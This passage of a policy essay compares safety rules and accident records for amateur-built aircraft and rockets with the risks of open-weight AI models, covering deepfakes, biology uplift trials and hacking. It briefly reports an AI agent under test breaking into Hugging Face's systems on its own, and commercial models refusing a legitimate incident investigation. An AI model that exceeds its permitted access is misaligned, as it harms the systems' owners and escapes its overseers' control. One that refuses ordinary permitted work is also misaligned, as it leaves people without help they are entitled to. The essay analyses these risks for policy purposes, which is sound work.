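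The 224 accidents in 2011 followed the same pattern. Fifty-four were fatal, and 67 of the 300 people on board died. Engines failed in 57 aircraft, but only eight of those accidents were fatal. Loss of control was slightly less common than engine failure but killed the most people. Half of those cases happened during take-off or early in the climb. Landing accidents were the most common, at 60, but only one was fatal.

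The engine problems were often small and specific to one aircraft. In April 2011 a homebuilt with about four hours of flight time caught fire over Ohio because a fuel line was loose where it met the pump. The pilot put out the fire and landed in a pasture. Other engines failed because of a badly fitted coolant hose or a clamp that had rubbed through an oil line. Engines converted from cars powered 15 percent of the accident aircraft in 2011 but 23 percent of those whose engines failed.

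The aircraft's structure rarely failed, which is surprising because the FAA doesn't approve the designs. The NTSB thought the spread of commercial kits had probably improved both design and construction. Only three of the 227 aircraft in the 2011 accidents were original designs.

A type certificate also covers how an aircraft behaves at low speed. The NTSB thought that unusual handling in some amateur-built aircraft and poorly prepared pilots both contributed to loss of control. The accident record can't separate these two causes, so it doesn't show that design approval achieves little.

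Wanttaja's analysis seems to contradict the NTSB's on this point. He found that pilot mishandling, which he calls "miscontrol", caused 38 percent of homebuilt accidents and 52 percent of accidents in his Cessna group. Mechanical problems caused 29 percent of the homebuilt accidents and 13 percent of the Cessna ones. His categories are broader, and "miscontrol" includes bad landings, which are common in factory-built aircraft, as well as loss of control in the air. He also classifies each accident by the event that started it, so he counts a misjudged emergency landing after an engine failure as an engine accident. In both analyses, homebuilts have more mechanical trouble.

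Walsh (2026) reports in *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* that loss of control accounted for 44 percent of deaths in fixed-wing general aviation from 2016 to 2025.

### Experienced pilots in unfamiliar aircraft

A general lack of flying experience doesn't explain the high accident rate of amateur-built aircraft. The pilots in these accidents between 2001 and 2010 had a median of 1,000 flying hours, compared with 810 for pilots in the NTSB's comparison group. But they had only 61 hours in the type of aircraft they crashed, compared with 152 for the comparison group.

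The NTSB concluded that more pilots should train in a similar aircraft before flying an unfamiliar one. It noted that 58 percent of the builders who answered a survey question about such training had done it before their first flight. Among the 227 pilots in the 2011 accidents, investigators found evidence of a training requirement for only 19, or 8 percent.

These percentages measure different things, because one counts pilots who trained and the other counts pilots who had been required to, usually by an insurance company. The NTSB acknowledged that it might have missed some training, particularly when the pilot had died. The difference in hours is better evidence, although it too compares only pilots who crashed.

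### The Australian study

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate aviation, found a similar pattern. Its *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013) covers single-engine propeller aeroplanes on Australia's main civil register from 1988 to 2010. Amateur-built aeroplanes had three times as many accidents as comparable factory-built ones on similar flights, and more than five times as many accidents that killed or seriously injured someone. Serious injuries accounted for much of the second ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with the NTSB's ratio for fatal accidents.

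The ATSB calculated accident rates from hours flown on private flights. It matched the amateur-built accidents with a sample of accidents in similar factory-built aeroplanes to study the causes and the pilots. More than half of the amateur-built accidents began with mechanical trouble, mostly engine failure, and a quarter began with loss of control. Structural failures were uncommon. As in the United States, pilots of amateur-built aircraft had more experience overall than pilots of factory-built ones, but less in the type they were flying. Mechanical failures were still more common in amateur-built aeroplanes than in factory-built ones after the test period.

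The study leaves out most Australian amateur-built aircraft. About three times as many fly under a separate organisation, Recreational Aviation Australia, which has its own rules for licences and maintenance. The ATSB excluded them to make the comparison fairer, so its results may not hold for these lighter aircraft. The study period also spans two sets of building rules, because Australia introduced an experimental certificate modelled on the American one in 1998.

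Even so, the agreement between the two countries makes it less likely that the higher risk is an accident of American record-keeping.

### The American trend since 2011

Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have become less frequent since 2011, when the NTSB counted 54. The later figures are for US government fiscal years, which run from October to September. AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* gives 51 for 2014 and 40 for 2015. The EAA reported 39 for 2022 and 28 for 2023. General Aviation News (2024) gave an initial count of 29 for 2024, and the EAA (2026) reported 29 for 2025.

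The EAA says fatal accidents fell by more than 25 percent in a decade. The fall is 27.5 percent if measured from 2015 and 43 percent if measured from 2014. Numbers this small also vary by chance. If the underlying level were 35 fatal accidents a year, most years would have between about 23 and 47. Three consecutive years at 28 or 29 are therefore better evidence of a real decline than a comparison of any two years.

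These figures are counts, not rates per flying hour. The winter issue of *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), published by GAJSC, a joint safety committee of government and industry, explains that general aviation as a whole has a target for fatal accidents per flying hour, while experimental aircraft have a yearly limit on the number of fatal accidents, based on the average of the previous three years. Experimental aircraft had 42 fatal accidents in fiscal 2025, against a limit of 43. Because the limit doesn't account for hours flown, they could also have met it if many owners had stopped flying. The EAA says flying hours have increased, which would mean the rate has fallen faster than the count, but its announcement gave no hourly rate for amateur-built aircraft.

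The EAA credits education rather than regulation for the fall in amateur-built aircraft accidents, citing its volunteer advisers and its newer training guidance for people who buy a used aircraft. Its evidence is that accidents fell as these programmes grew, but general aviation as a whole also became safer over the same period. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 0.83 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for all general aviation in fiscal 2017. The joint committee's provisional figure for 2025 is 0.61, a fall of 27 percent. Its estimate for fiscal 2026 was 0.52 on 24 August, according to the summer issue of GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026). Part of the improvement in amateur-built aircraft may therefore come from changes that made all general aviation safer, such as better pilot training or instruments that warn of an approaching loss of lift.

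That may not be the whole explanation, since the FAA noted particular improvement among amateur-built and other experimental aircraft in 2024. Better kits could have contributed, as could the changes to flight testing that followed the NTSB study. The number of new aircraft also matters, because first flights are so dangerous that a year in which fewer builders finish should have fewer deaths even if no aircraft or pilot is safer. Separating these explanations would require annual flight hours and accident counts for new and older aircraft separately.

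The number of non-fatal accidents doesn't always rise and fall with the number of fatal ones. According to Flying's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) counted 145 accidents in fixed-wing amateur-built aircraft in 2022, 31 of them fatal, and found that the total rose in 2023. The 31 fatal accidents are consistent with the EAA's 39 because AOPA's figure covers only fixed-wing aircraft. General aviation overall had a good year in 2023 and a better one in 2024, when the fatal accident rate fell from 0.65 to 0.57 per 100,000 hours, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026).

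### Rockets, where nobody counts the flights

Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for amateur rockets. Model rocket flights leave no official record, and a single FAA authorization can cover a day of high-power launches. Clubs may keep their own records, but people who launch alone have no reason to.

Rocketry deaths are easier to find than flights, but the total depends on which deaths are counted. In 2016 a home-made rocket exploded in Thousand Oaks, California, and killed a teenager who was trying to power a skateboard with it. In 2020 the stuntman Mike Hughes died near Barstow, California, when a steam-powered rocket he had built crashed with him inside. Neither was a normal hobby flight, because model rockets must have factory-made motors and amateur rockets may not carry people. An assessment of how safe the hobby is when people follow the rules can reasonably leave out both deaths.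 But the rules are also meant to discourage dangerous alternatives, and an assessment of whether they succeed should include both.

Rocketry associations and manufacturers have long claimed that people have flown hundreds of millions of model rockets with very few serious injuries. Even a rough total is useful when accidents are this rare. If there had been 500 million flights and no deaths, a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials, would put the risk below one death in 167 million flights with 95 percent confidence. If there had been only 50 million flights, the limit would still be very low, at one in 17 million.

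This reasoning doesn't extend to high-power rockets. They are heavier and faster, and they fly so much less often that they would barely change a total made up almost entirely of small cardboard rockets. A safety claim for high-power rocketry needs its own count of flights and injuries, ideally broken down by motor size.

### What a rate for open models would need

Calculating an accident rate for open-weight models would require a definition of an accident, a count of uses and a way to tell which model was involved.

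Aviation's definitions are fairly precise. The ATSB counts an accident when the operation of an aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, or destroys or seriously damages the aircraft or other property. A serious injury is one that would usually put a person in hospital within seven days. AI can cause physical harm too, but it can also help with fraud, produce a fake sexual image or give bad advice that somebody ignores. A single count of all these would consist mostly of whichever kind was easiest to find. It would be more useful to have a separate rate, with a minimum severity, for each kind of harm.

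Existing collections of AI incidents define their events broadly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers cases from the news and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. Both collections cover harms to people's rights and property as well as injuries. Neither has a count of how often people used AI without anything going wrong.

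For open models, the hardest part of an accident rate to measure is the amount of use. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can count requests, but no one collects that count from copies of an open model running on people's laptops. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one copy may sit unused while another answers millions of questions for a business. The FAA also has to estimate flying hours, but it can survey registered aircraft owners, and there is no such register for open models.

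Without a count of total use, incident numbers could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether open or closed models are safer. Suppose that in one year investigators traced 20 serious incidents to open models and 40 to closed ones. If open models handled 10 percent of all requests, their incident rate would be 4.5 times that of closed models. If they handled 40 percent, it would be a quarter lower. The comparison could also change if incidents were counted per model or per user instead of per request, just as aviation accident rates differ when counted per aircraft or per hour. An average over all open models could also hide a few dangerous ones, just as an average over all amateur rockets mostly reflects the small ones.

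Tracing an incident to a model is often difficult as well. Although a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and usually has a registration, the NTSB still had to correct hundreds of entries. A fraudulent email or fake photograph usually carries no sign of which model produced it. Investigators who know the base model may still not know whether someone had fine-tuned it, or whether the fine-tuning contributed to the harm. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer and the organisation that used the system, but it relies on the original reports for this information.

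Investigators can learn which causes of accidents need attention without knowing how often a technology is used. The NTSB's study of the 2011 amateur-built accidents showed, without data on flying hours, that engines and loss of control deserved more attention than structural strength. A similar study of AI incidents could examine how often a modifier had removed safeguards, or how often the user had misunderstood what the model could do. But the NTSB set out to examine every amateur-built accident that year. Collections of AI incidents based on news reports miss victims who never go public and over-represent well-known products, so the causes that appear most often in them may not be the most common.

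## Whose risk it is

The FAA allows amateur-built aircraft even though it knows they crash more often than comparable factory-built ones. The case for allowing them starts with the idea that adults should be free to risk their own lives for something they value. Flying restrictions can keep the danger to everybody else small. Builders will be careful without much supervision because they will be on board if something breaks. A light aircraft also carries only a few people, which limits the harm one failure can do.

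This argument separates risks that people accept from risks that others impose on them, but it also assumes that the harm will be accidental. Aviation regulators can usually concentrate on accidents, in which the machine does something its operator didn't want. But several of the worst things people could do with open-weight models are misuse, in which the operator wants the harm and the machine may work perfectly.

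### Pilots and passengers

According to FAA guidance from 1990, the agency in 1983 stopped inspecting amateur-built aircraft during construction, and its inspectors have since checked for acceptable workmanship and set the operating limitations "necessary to protect persons and property not involved in this activity". In another edition of the guidance, the FAA said that "overly stringent" requirements should not inhibit amateurs in choosing a design.

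The 1990 guidance recommends many measures to protect occupants but doesn't require them. It strongly recommends approved seat belts and shoulder harnesses, and suggests padding sharp corners in the cabin. It also recommends aircraft-quality material for wing spars and other main structural parts, but builders may use something else. The FAA hasn't left pilots entirely to their own judgement, though, because a check on workmanship protects them as well as people on the ground.

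Passengers can accept the risk only if they know about it. The word "experimental" must appear near each entrance in letters at least two inches high. In aircraft with more than one seat, the placard about safety regulations must be in full view of the passengers. The pilot must also tell each person carried that the aircraft is experimental, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*.

Passengers learn from these warnings that the aircraft is different, but not how much more dangerous it is. The placard doesn't give the fatal accident rate per hour, which has been several times that of similar factory-built aircraft, or the pilot's time in the model, which may be only four hours. If each of the 227 amateur-built aircraft in the 2011 accidents had one pilot, about a quarter of the 300 people on board were passengers. Keeping passengers out during the test period probably protects them better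 than the placard does.

### People on the ground

People under the flight path have not accepted the risk, so regulators try to keep the aircraft away from them. Federal regulations ban experimental aircraft from flying over densely populated areas unless their operating limitations allow it, which they usually do. According to EAA's *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?*, the usual limitations permit take-offs and landings over such areas, as well as other flights if air traffic control directs the pilot there or the aircraft is high enough that an engine failure wouldn't endanger people below.

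The height requirement is sensible protection against engine failure, because height gives a pilot time to glide somewhere empty. It protects less against loss of control during take-off, when the aircraft is low and the rules let it fly over houses.

Even so, light aircraft rarely kill people on the ground. AOPA's *GA safer than ever despite recent accidents* (2025) cites NTSB data showing 25 general aviation accidents and incidents that did so between 2013 and 2022. Some of the aircraft were on the ground at the time, so the victims may include people working around them at airfields. AOPA, which represents pilots, notes that lightning killed 216 people in the same decade, but the aircraft figure counts events rather than deaths.

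A better comparison is with all fatal accidents. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 1,718 for fiscal years 2017 to 2024, or about 215 a year. The 2.5 accidents a year that killed someone on the ground were roughly one in 85 of these, although the two counts cover periods that only partly overlap. Amateur-built aircraft have recently had about 29 fatal accidents a year. At the same rate, one of those would kill someone on the ground about every three years. The true figure could be lower, because the general aviation fleet includes much heavier aircraft. It would have to be many times higher to undermine the claim that bystanders face little danger.

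### Does it matter that the builder is on board?

Judging by the 2011 accidents, most builders fly their own aircraft during the test period, when flying is most dangerous. Fear of crashing gives them a reason to be careful, but not the skill to notice a loose fuel line or recover from a loss of lift, and the accident record suggests that many lack that skill. The incentive also changes when the builder sells the aircraft, because the person at risk is then someone who didn't build it.

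Amateur rocketry lacks this incentive, because nobody is on board and the flier stands back with the spectators. Other protections replace the builder's self-interest. A manufacturer makes the motor, a safety officer checks the rocket, and everyone stands farther back for larger motors. The hobby's safety record appears good, though nobody has counted the flights properly. That record suggests that light rules can work when builders don't risk their own lives, if somebody else checks the dangerous parts and the harm from a failure stays small.

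Failures stay small in both hobbies. A crash usually destroys the aircraft, and a rocket's motor burns for seconds. A bad kit design can put the same fault into hundreds of aircraft, but they don't all crash at once, so the other owners can learn of the fault from the first accident.

### When the harm is deliberate

Inspections, warnings and test flights rely on the operator wanting to survive, and do almost nothing to stop one who doesn't. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period*, a study of NTSB reports from around the time of the September 2001 attacks, identified 14 deliberate crashes, in which 14 pilots or student pilots died. Searches of the reports for murder-suicides found no further cases.

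These few cases from a limited period can't show that an attack with a light aircraft would always be minor. Still, such an attack normally kills the pilot, and a small aircraft carries little weight and fuel. Those facts limit misuse more than the rules for amateurs do. A rocket has no pilot to deter, which is one reason the rules for rocketry restrict guidance systems that could steer a rocket to a target.

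### Who accepts the risk of an open model

Someone who fine-tunes a model to help with a novel and runs it at home bears most of the risk. The model may give them bad advice or waste their weekend. The argument that people may accept risks to themselves applies here at least as well as it does to a solo flight.

Publishing a modified model exposes other people to its risks. Those who download it are a little like passengers, and the model card, the description on its download page, can serve as the placard. If the card states what the modifier changed and tested, they can decide for themselves whether to use the model. But the card can get lost when someone copies the weights or merges them into another model, and people who use a chatbot built on the model may never see it. Nor does a warning help people targeted by a scam or a fake photograph made with the model.

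People who modify open-weight models are seldom among those a published model might hurt. Their care has to come from reputation, conscience and the threat of prosecution rather than the fear that makes a pilot careful, and all three are weaker when the modifier is anonymous. The developer's caution before release also matters more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives three reasons for getting pre-release checks right: open-weight models have less protection, they favour attackers over defenders, and nobody can recall them.

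### Sexual deepfakes

The clearest evidence of harm from amateur modification concerns fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of them generated realistic pictures of one identifiable person. Users downloaded the tagged models nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

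Most of these models were small add-ons to an existing image model, made with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised that the whole process took 15 minutes on a consumer machine. Of the 2,804 uploaders, about half had shared only one such model, while one had uploaded 975. Not all the people depicted were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

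Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They classed 2,081 of them, about 14 percent, as deepfake models. Of these, 96 percent depicted women. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the consent of the person shown.

The study found a large supply of tools for this abuse and strong signs of intent, but it didn't measure how many sexual images people made. The researchers generated none, for ethical reasons, and a download may lead to no images or to thousands. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the Civitai models "sexy" but only 77 of them "nude". The researchers suspect that many uploaders hid a sexual purpose because the site banned sexual depictions of real people. The totals also leave out models that people made and kept private.

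Almost none of the argument for light rules applies in this case. The woman depicted hasn't accepted the risk, and often won't know that the model exists. The person who made it is in no danger from it. More careful engineering wouldn't help, because a better model produces a more convincing fake. Each model is usually made to depict one person, which limits who can be hurt, but it can produce images of her indefinitely.

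### Biological weapons

The best evidence for biology comes from a laboratory experiment rather than incident counts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus.

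Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

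So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They also made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying the DNA assembly. The participants were beginners, so the result may not hold for a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting the model's mistakes.

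The choice of models limits the result further. The trial used only closed models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released by August 2025. Their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so in that respect they resembled open models without safeguards. But open models have since surpassed that generation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Overall capability isn't the same as laboratory skill, but the trial can't show the most that today's open models could add.

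Biology is also where the assumption of limited harm is weakest, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed. *Open Questions On Open Weights* nevertheless makes a case for waiting. AI would presumably make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would then react strongly. The essay also cites Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median death toll is zero.

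People in aviation learn from each crash and make changes before the next, but this works only if small failures come first. The essay concedes that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a very large attack may become possible before any small one has occurred. For a contagious agent, that seems to me a decisive objection to relying on early warnings alone.

### Hacking

Open models can now do serious hacking work, at least in tests. UK AISI and CAISI reported Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network. Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser component into working attacks, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The best earlier open model scored 24 percent. In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks while it strengthened safety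 controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The aftermath of the release is harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited Lambert's earlier prediction that the world would have been "more or less fine" if a model as capable as Claude Mythos had become public in April. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had roughly the same ability and that there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his view, but admitted he was nervous and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs.

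Reported flaws can rise without a rise in harm, since defenders look for flaws in order to fix them. Lambert also describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computers of visitors using Firefox. The attack worked, but a criminal would still have to lure victims to the site. None of this evidence shows how many real break-ins depended on an open model.

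People could easily blame the wrong kind of model for an incident. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company could not tell at first whether a closed or an open model was responsible. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) attributes the break-in to a model that OpenAI was testing, which had acted on its own. The break-in was an accident and did not involve an amateur.

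People running computer systems haven't agreed to be attacked, and a hacker seldom suffers from the tool's mistakes. The damage can spread, because millions of copies of a program may share the same flaw. But victims can restore their files and developers can distribute a fix, so the damage is easier to contain than an epidemic, though the repairs may come too late for the first victims.

### What defenders gain

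The same intrusion gave Hugging Face a reason to value open models. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from a criminal. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and it sent no stolen passwords outside the company's systems. The company added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

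Smaller organisations could benefit as well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that many can't afford to hire people to test their defences, and AI agents could do some of that work. The most credible near-term uses, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), are narrower jobs, such as drafting fixes or examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. A cheaper model might not save money, because it may produce more false alarms for people to check.

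These benefits are a reason against restricting hacking ability, but they don't apply to every harm. For example, having her own deepfake model doesn't protect a woman from deepfakes of her.

### Should only the added risk count?

Supporters of open weights respond to evidence of misuse by arguing that only the additional risk from releasing the weights, usually called marginal risk, should count. If a criminal could do the same thing with a closed model or an ordinary search engine, they argue, the release adds no danger.

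The US Commerce Department took this approach in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. The report compared their risks and benefits with those of closed models and existing technology, and concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open models at that time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, also calls for attention to marginal risk.

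The comparison is fair, and aviation regulators make it too. Factory-built aircraft fly over cities every day, while the FAA puts extra limits on amateur-built ones because nobody has approved their designs. But the result depends on what the comparison includes.

People made sexual deepfakes with Photoshop long before image models existed, and closed models can produce them too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's closed model, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. But nobody can put similar pressure on a model that is already on thousands of private computers, and that loss of control is an added risk.

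Cost matters as well as capability. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argues that cheaper fine-tuning makes attacks cheaper without changing what attackers hope to gain, so more people will find them worthwhile. Defenders get cheaper tools too, which might make attacks harder. Chan and colleagues expected attackers to gain more on balance, but were very uncertain, particularly about cybersecurity. For hacking, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that open models are much cheaper to run than comparable closed ones.

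Measuring each release against the tools already available also has a problem, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise the chance of some attack by 10 percent, each increase looks tolerable, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year.

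The short lag between closed and open models does not settle how much a release adds to the risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes that lag from the time a given attacker would need to find a substitute, and from the time before anyone carries out an attack or puts a defence in place. If a company withheld its weights, a government hacking team might not be delayed at all, while a lone criminal might be delayed by a year.

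### Which premises hold for which harms

| Activity or harm | Have those at risk accepted it? | Does the maker share the danger? | How far can one failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built aircraft | Pilots and warned passengers have; people below have not, but few die | Yes, until the aircraft is sold | One crash |
| Amateur rockets | Fliers and spectators have | Only as a spectator | One flight |
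| Private, harmless use of an open model | Yes | Yes | Little beyond the user |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | No | Usually one person per model, but without limit on images |
| Hacking | No | Rarely | Many systems, until developers and owners fix them |
| Biological weapons | No | Not the person who modified the model | Possibly across a population |

The case for light rules is strongest for people who experiment privately and for those who publish models that add little to anyone's ability to cause harm. Regulators can address deepfakes without restricting image fine-tuning in general, because they can single out models that depict an identifiable person without that person's consent. Models that help attackers hack are harder to single out, since defenders want the same skills, and a rule would have to weigh what each side gains. In biology, a regulator can't safely wait for an accident record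 like aviation's.

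## Rules that grow with the danger

Regulators can rarely work out exactly how dangerous each aircraft, rocket or AI model is before deciding how closely to oversee it, so they usually set a threshold. They choose something measurable that tends to rise with the danger and add duties for anyone above a set number. For example, anyone with scales can check whether an aircraft weighs less than 254 pounds, so people don't have to agree on how likely it is to kill someone.

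Most thresholds in aviation and rocketry are based on size, such as weight, speed or total impulse. Others are based on what the machine can do, such as steer itself to a target. Size is easier to measure, but a small machine can have dangerous capabilities. For AI models, the equivalent choice is between the amount of computation used in training and what the finished model can do.

The FAA certifies aircraft along what it calls a "safety continuum", with requirements that become stricter as an aircraft's capability and permitted uses expose the public to more risk (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification*, 2025).

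### Ultralights, light-sport aircraft and amateur-built aircraft

The lightest US rules apply to ultralights. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a powered ultralight as a single-seat machine for sport or recreation that weighs less than 254 pounds (115 kilograms) empty and holds at most 5 gallons of fuel. Its top speed in level flight must be no more than 55 knots (102 kilometres an hour), and its stall speed, below which the wing can't hold it up, no more than 24 knots. An ultralight needs no airworthiness certificate or registration, and its pilot can be any age and needs no licence, training or medical examination. If an FAA inspector asks, the operator must show that the machine is within the limits.

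A single-seat aircraft has no passenger to hurt, and low weight and speed reduce the energy of a crash. Floats and emergency safety devices don't count toward the weight limit, so an owner doesn't have to give up a parachute to stay under it.

Light-sport aircraft are larger, and most come from a factory. The FAA created the category in 2004 for aircraft with up to two seats, a maximum take-off weight of 1,320 pounds and a top speed of 120 knots. Manufacturers declare that the aircraft meets standards written by industry bodies and accepted by the FAA, and they don't need a type certificate.

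The weight limit kept safety equipment off these aircraft. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the proposal that led to the current rule, the limit left too little spare weight for airbags, stronger landing gear and parachutes that lower the whole aircraft. The FAA had granted eleven exemptions, including one for aircraft of up to 1,850 pounds. It also noted that heavier aircraft are steadier in turbulence, which makes the pilot's work easier.

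The final rule, known as MOSAIC, removed the weight limit. Officials announced it at the EAA's annual air show (AIN, *FAA Announces Final Mosaic Rule Oshkosh Event*, 2025), and the new certification limits took effect on 24 July 2026 (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*). A light-sport aeroplane may now have four seats and a top speed of 250 knots, but its stall speed with the flaps extended must not exceed 61 knots (Code of Federal Regulations, *Eligibility*, 2025).

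Stall speed limits weight indirectly. In steady flight at the stall speed V, the wing's lift just equals the aircraft's weight W:

W = ½ρV²SC

Here ρ is the air density, S is the wing's area and C is the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach. For a given wing and air density, the permitted weight rises with the square of the permitted stall speed. The 2023 proposal would have raised the limit from 45 to 54 knots with the flaps retracted, allowing 1.44 times the weight on the same wing and more on a bigger one. The FAA expected this to limit aeroplanes to about 3,000 pounds. Stall speed is also a fairly direct measure of danger, because a pilot can't land an aeroplane much more slowly than it stalls.

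This measure doesn't work for helicopters, which can hover. In 2023, the FAA asked the public how it might limit their weight instead. The current rule limits helicopters to two seats.

The FAA justified the wider category by comparing fatal accident rates since 2011. The rate for light-sport aeroplanes was between those for amateur-built aeroplanes and small factory-built ones with type certificates, as the agency had intended. This doesn't show that the design standards made the difference. When the FAA assessed 14 light-sport manufacturers, most could not fully back up their declarations that their aircraft met the standards. Low weight and speed may account for some of the good record, and MOSAIC relaxes the limits on both. The FAA responded to the assessment with regular audits, and the new rule requires manufacturers to train the employees who make these declarations.

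Amateur-built aircraft have no limit on size at all.

| | Ultralight (powered) | Light-sport aeroplane | Amateur-built aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 1 | Up to 4 | No limit |
| Weight | Under 254 lb empty | No set limit | No limit |
| Top speed | 55 knots | 250 knots | No limit |
| Stall speed | 24 knots | 61 knots with flaps extended | No limit |
| Design standards | None | Industry standards accepted by the FAA | None |
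| Inspection before first flight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's licence | No | Yes | Yes |

The FAA ranks amateur-built aircraft below light-sport ones for safety because amateur-built designs don't have to meet any standard. In practice, nearly all amateur-built aircraft are small. When the FAA proposed loosening the light-sport rules, only 131 of the 27,486 on the register had more than four seats. The agency hoped that more capable light-sport aircraft would attract people who might otherwise have chosen amateur-built ones. If they do, loosening the light-sport rules could make flying safer overall.

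### Classifying a rocket

The FAA's *Requirements for Amateur Rocket Activities* (2008) created the current three classes of amateur rocket. Class 1 rockets, known as model rockets, may contain up to 125 grams of slow-burning propellant and weigh up to 1,500 grams. They must be made of paper, wood or breakable plastic, with no substantial metal parts. Class 2 covers other rockets with a total impulse of up to 40,960 newton-seconds. Class 3 covers more powerful rockets, up to the amateur limits of 889,600 newton-seconds and an altitude of 150 kilometres.

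Suppose somebody builds a fibreglass rocket that weighs 2.5 kilograms at launch. Its motor produces an average thrust of 200 newtons for two seconds, for a total impulse of 200 × 2 = 400 newton-seconds. A typical solid propellant delivers about 2,000 newton-seconds per kilogram, so the motor holds roughly 200 grams of propellant.

The rocket is too heavy and has too much propellant for Class 1. Its impulse of 400 newton-seconds puts it in Class 2, at about 1 percent of that class's limit. Uninvolved people must be at least 457 metres away or a quarter of the expected altitude, whichever is greater. If the flier expects the rocket to reach 800 metres, a quarter of that is 200 metres, so the minimum distance is 457 metres.

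At 800 metres the rocket would enter controlled airspace in most of the country, so the flier needs FAA authorization and must apply at least 45 days ahead. The flier, or the organiser of a club launch, must notify air traffic control one to three days before the launch. An adult must be in charge, and cloud must cover no more than half the sky. The flier may launch at night or within 5 nautical miles of an airport (the distance given in NAR's *FAA Regulations*) only if the authorization specifically allows it.

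To classify a rocket, the FAA adds up the impulse of all its motors. A rocket with two motors of 25,000 newton-seconds each is in Class 3, even though either motor alone would put it in Class 2. Applicants for Class 3 must also describe the rocket's maximum range, its stability throughout the flight and the area where it and any discarded parts are likely to land. The FAA expected about 198 Class 2 authorizations a year and only two for Class 3, few enough for its engineers to study each one closely.

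### Where the numbers come from

The FAA first proposed a Class 2 limit of 163,840 newton-seconds. Hobbyists label motors with letters, and each letter covers up to twice the impulse of the one before. They pointed out that 40,960 was the top of the "O" range, matched the existing fire-safety code and covered most amateur launches. Rockets with more impulse could pass 25,000 feet. The FAA adopted that limit but refused a similar request to move the outer limit, which is a round 200,000 pound-seconds but falls in the middle of the "T" range.

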